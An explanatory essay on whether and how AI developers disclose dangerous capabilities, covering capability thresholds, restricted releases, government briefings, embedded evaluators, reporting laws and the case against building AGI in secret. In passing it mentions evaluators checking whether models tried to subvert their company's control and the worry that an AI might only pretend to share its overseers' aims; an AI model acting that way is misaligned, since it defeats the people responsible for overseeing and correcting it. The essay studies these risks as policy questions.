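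- the results, which might prompt a government to start a weapons programme
- the test questions, which someone could use to train another model
- the techniques that got the model to show what it could do
- any model that the testers deliberately trained to be dangerous

The public loses little if testers keep the last three private. The results are harder to handle, because a competitor that learns it is behind may cut back on safety to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers tell each other only when a model passes certain thresholds, set high enough to reveal little, and wait until the model's release to share more. Developers would report unexpected misbehaviour promptly, usually with only an outline of how they trained the model.

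Companies now make some announcements of this kind in the system cards they publish with new models. In 2026 Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its CB-1 threshold, which concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns help with new ones. Readers learn roughly how dangerous the model is, but nothing about making a weapon. OpenAI similarly classed Astra as "Critical", the top level of its scale for cyberattack abilities, without explaining how to use those abilities.

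Like AISI's published scores, these labels do little to prevent a race. A threshold does reveal less than a score, since two models that have both passed it may differ widely in capability. But the labels can also mislead, because a model that falls just short of CB-2 gets the same label as one that barely reached CB-1, and readers may take "not CB-2" to mean "safe".

Outsiders also have to trust the company's judgement about which side of the line a model is on. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose giving more detail to people who could check it:

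| Information | Governments | Other developers | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current and planned training, including methods and computing power | Yes | No | No |
| Test results, accidents, near misses and dangerous abilities | Yes | Yes, if they share their own | Yes |
| Safeguards, including the ones that failed | Yes | Yes, if they share their own | Yes |

The general public isn't among the recipients. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, because a technique for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard but also makes the model more capable. A developer who shares it may make a competitor's product both safer and better.

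### Holding back the model

A company can also announce a model and restrict who may use it. In February 2019 OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use the largest version to produce spam and fake news. It released bigger versions in stages, ending with the largest that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates had built a copy by August, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

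The delay kept GPT-2 from people who couldn't build their own, but competitors could learn immediately from the paper OpenAI had published describing its approach and results. The same probably happened on a larger scale with GPT-3. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, cites research suggesting that GPT-3's release helped similar models spread by attracting publicity and revealing technical insights.

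Claude Mythos Preview could do far more harm than GPT-2, so Anthropic had a stronger reason to restrict it in April 2026. The companies it chose could look for flaws in their software before criminals had a similar tool. That head start lasted about two months, until Anthropic publicly released a model of the same class. Hyperdimensional's *New Sages Unrivalled* predicted that models this capable would almost certainly spread widely before anyone had fixed all critical software, but two months is still useful to a company that knows which flaws to fix.

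The announcement did make some people think in terms of a race. The next day, PJ Media's *The Government Claims That Anthropic's 'Mythos' Is a 'Generational Leap'* (2026), a piece of conservative commentary, declared "a genuine arms race" with China and Russia. Small Wars Journal's *Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) told its military readers that AI was becoming a "national security asset". Neither outlet builds AI or sets policy. OpenAI, which was reportedly already finishing a similar model, probably learned little from the announcement, as did the state-sponsored hackers who had used Claude the year before. Nobody has shown whether the publicity attracted less skilled criminals.

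Restricting a model can also make it more desirable. The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* criticized government limits on access as "great marketing" for AI companies. But Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, who was working at OpenAI by September, arguing that companies earn high margins on a new model only until competitors catch up, so every week of delay costs them money. If he is right, a long restriction is more convincing evidence than a short one that a company believes its own warnings, because the company loses more money by keeping it in place.

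### Telling the government first

A private briefing warns officials who could protect the public, and it keeps the news from criminals if nobody leaks it. But those officials are also the people Karnofsky most feared would want to win a race.

After Anthropic told officials about Mythos, the Trump administration moved towards controlling the model. *Dawn of the “national security” tier of AI* discusses a New York Times report from May 2026 that the White House was considering vetting AI models before release, with Mythos's hacking ability as the immediate cause. Mowshowitz wrote in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that the Commerce Department was deciding who could use the most powerful model, and that intelligence agencies were disputing its right to do so. The public announcement came only days after the briefings became known, so the administration's response can't be credited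 to the briefings alone.

So the officials did respond to a claim about AI's power with caution, at least towards the company that made it. But the government also favoured its own side that summer by lifting its block on a later model, Mythos 5, for more than 100 American institutions. A contributor to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* argued that such controls could convince China that American AI companies were part of a national-security project. Warnings about safety would then look like an excuse for keeping the technology from China, and both governments might bring their AI companies under closer control.

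*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes three groups that want access to powerful models: governments, independent evaluators, and the researchers and companies that defend computer systems. Briefing a government does not inform the other two groups. It may not even inform the whole government. America's civilian cyber-defence agency, for example, had no access to Mythos. A hospital in another country may use the same vulnerable software and receive no warning.

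### Keeping research unpublished

In 2023 Anthropic said that it rarely published research on making AI more capable because it didn't want to speed up progress. It had also held off releasing a first version of its chatbot, Claude, which it finished in the spring of 2022. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, suggested around the same time that the industry might have to stop publishing openly.

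Secrecy weakens the race chain by denying competitors the methods that money alone can't buy. Wasil and colleagues argue that it is also reversible, since a company can publish a finding later but can't withdraw one it has already published. They propose storing findings in private, time-stamped repositories so that researchers can still prove who was first. Gregory Breit's committee offered nuclear physicists a similar arrangement in 1940.

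Later disclosure doesn't fully undo secrecy, though, because a safety researcher who learns of a problem a year late has lost a year they could have spent working on it. Wasil and colleagues accept that restricting information may keep it from people who could find flaws, and that companies often want to publish to attract investors and staff.

Anthropic kept its methods largely private but still joined the race. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had shown how much demand there was. By 2026 it was announcing models it described as far ahead of everyone else's. Competitors can see that such a model is worth matching even if they don't know how Anthropic trained it.

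The motive for secrecy has also become harder to identify. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about the company's safety work would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Both reasons are believable, but an outsider who sees only that something is missing can't tell which one applies.

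### Letting outsiders check

An evaluator who works inside a company can see evidence the company withholds and tell the public her conclusions. METR tried a limited version of this in early 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, AI companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR wrote each company a private report and, after the companies approved what it could disclose, published a joint account.

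In September Amodei and Altman promised to go further and give evaluators access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access on the grounds that evaluators had usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Those tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

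Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, and METR will publish its findings. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but said the access fell short of Altman's promise.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how an evaluator can leave out evidence without misleading readers, who should still know when some is missing. Six Apollo staff will spend four months checking, among other things, whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert the company's control. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a finding to be cut just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish what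 employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

These arrangements have practical weaknesses:

- **Staffing.** Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.
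- **Money.** Anthropic also appointed the consultancy Accenture and is paying for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued that nobody with significant other business with an AI company should evaluate it.
- **Fear.** OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but employees who believe it may be less willing to talk to an evaluator.

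Independent checks could also help slow the race. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a model, "Racing to Ruin", in which two companies must each judge whether the other is rational enough to stop. With moderate trust, they might stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, the chance that two rational companies race forever is roughly proportional to the square of the odds that a company is irrational, so halving those odds cuts the chance to about a quarter. Clark concludes that a slowdown would require companies to share information about their progress, and tools for verifying it. This supports openness more strongly than the earlier race models did, but it depends on competitors trusting what they learn.

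### Making companies report

A company can refuse to let evaluators in unless a law removes that choice. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand information from companies that make general-purpose models, and to fine them for misleading answers. The Commission has to protect trade secrets, so it can learn things that competitors don't.

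A reporting deadline wouldn't teach anyone how to misuse AI, and a company could meet it without telling investors much about its next product. Its main limit is that a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Because OpenAI took so long to find the Medicare intrusion, the news might still have taken about 66 days to reach the prime minister's office if Australia had had a 72-hour rule, instead of 92. And a law that covers only accidents won't reveal a powerful model that has behaved well so far.

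### Should anyone build AGI in secret?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks secrecy about such a model would be disastrous. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025, he guesses that companies announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it. METR estimated that the length of task AI can handle doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, insiders would have models that can handle tasks about 1.3 to 2.4 times as long as the best public models can. He expects companies to keep AGI secret even longer because they fear a public backlash, competitors and government intervention.

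He objects that a few dozen people would then have to judge whether the AI was trustworthy, while a similarly small group of executives and White House officials decided which of their worries to ignore. They could easily approve an AI that was only pretending to share their aims. If it did obey them, they would hold unprecedented power over everyone else.

Kokotajlo used to think openness would cause a more intense race. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that Chinese spies would find out what was happening even if the American public didn't. He points out that the Manhattan Project hid the bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He therefore wants companies to promise not to build AGI in secret. Once their models reach an agreed score, he would have them:

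- publish the best results of their internal models
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to those models
- publish a "safety case", a detailed argument that what they are doing is safe, and let employees criticise it in public

He would still keep the models' underlying files away from terrorists. He admits that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but he thinks 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would go into checking for danger.

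One commenter on the forum version of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objected that openness could tell competing companies a lot, because American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Internal results would show them which research to copy and help them raise money, and access to a model would let them train their own on its answers. The commenter also suspected that careful companies tend to guard their secrets best, so a rule that forced everyone to share might help reckless companies most.

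Another commenter replied that people in the industry and their investors mostly already know what is happening. People outside the industry don't, and without a credible source they can dismiss what they hear as hype. The commenter also thought that monitoring 10,000 researchers would prevent most misuse. The first reader accepted some of this and agreed that more transparency would probably make companies spend more on safety, but saw a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would have the opposite effect.

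They disagree mainly about how much openness would speed up competitors, and nobody has measured that. The effect probably differs between Kokotajlo's proposals. A safety case explains why a company thinks it can control its AI, so it is of limited use to someone trying to build a more powerful one. Access to the model reveals far more. A government could require only the safety case, but outsiders would then find it harder to check.

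A contributor to *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* doubts that the danger Kokotajlo describes is likely. He or she expects progress to speed up gradually, with many competitors, which would make it hard for one company to pull far ahead unnoticed. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay doubted that publicity would help, because the American government would take control. The handling of Mythos gives this second objection some support, since American officials responded to what they learned by deciding who could have the model.

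Some people want even more openness than Kokotajlo does. *Total research transparency would be nice* discusses a proposal to let every AI researcher see and run nearly everything that any other can, so that they could agree on what to ban. In July 2026, 235 companies signed a letter defending models that anyone can download (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). They argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. That is true, but a company can't withdraw a downloadable model from attackers after releasing it, and many of the signatories profit when such models spread.

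### Who stays uninformed?

| Option | Who learns the most | Who may still know too little |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the danger to builders | People who listen to the whole argument | People who hear only that AI is powerful |
| Publishing the finding without the method | The public, investors and rivals | Researchers who want to check the finding, and defenders who need the details |
| Restricting the model | The chosen users | Small organisations, foreign defenders and safety researchers without access |
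| Briefing governments privately | Selected officials | Voters, other agencies and other countries |
| Keeping research unpublished | The company's staff | Outside safety researchers and regulators |
| Admitting evaluators | The evaluators | Readers who need the evidence that the company removed |
| Requiring reports by law | The regulator | People outside its territory, and everyone if the company hasn't noticed the problem |

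Investors and rival companies rarely appear in the last column. They follow announcements closely, and they can try a product without knowing how its makers built it. A private briefing is the option most likely to hide a new capability from them, but it also hides the capability from voters.
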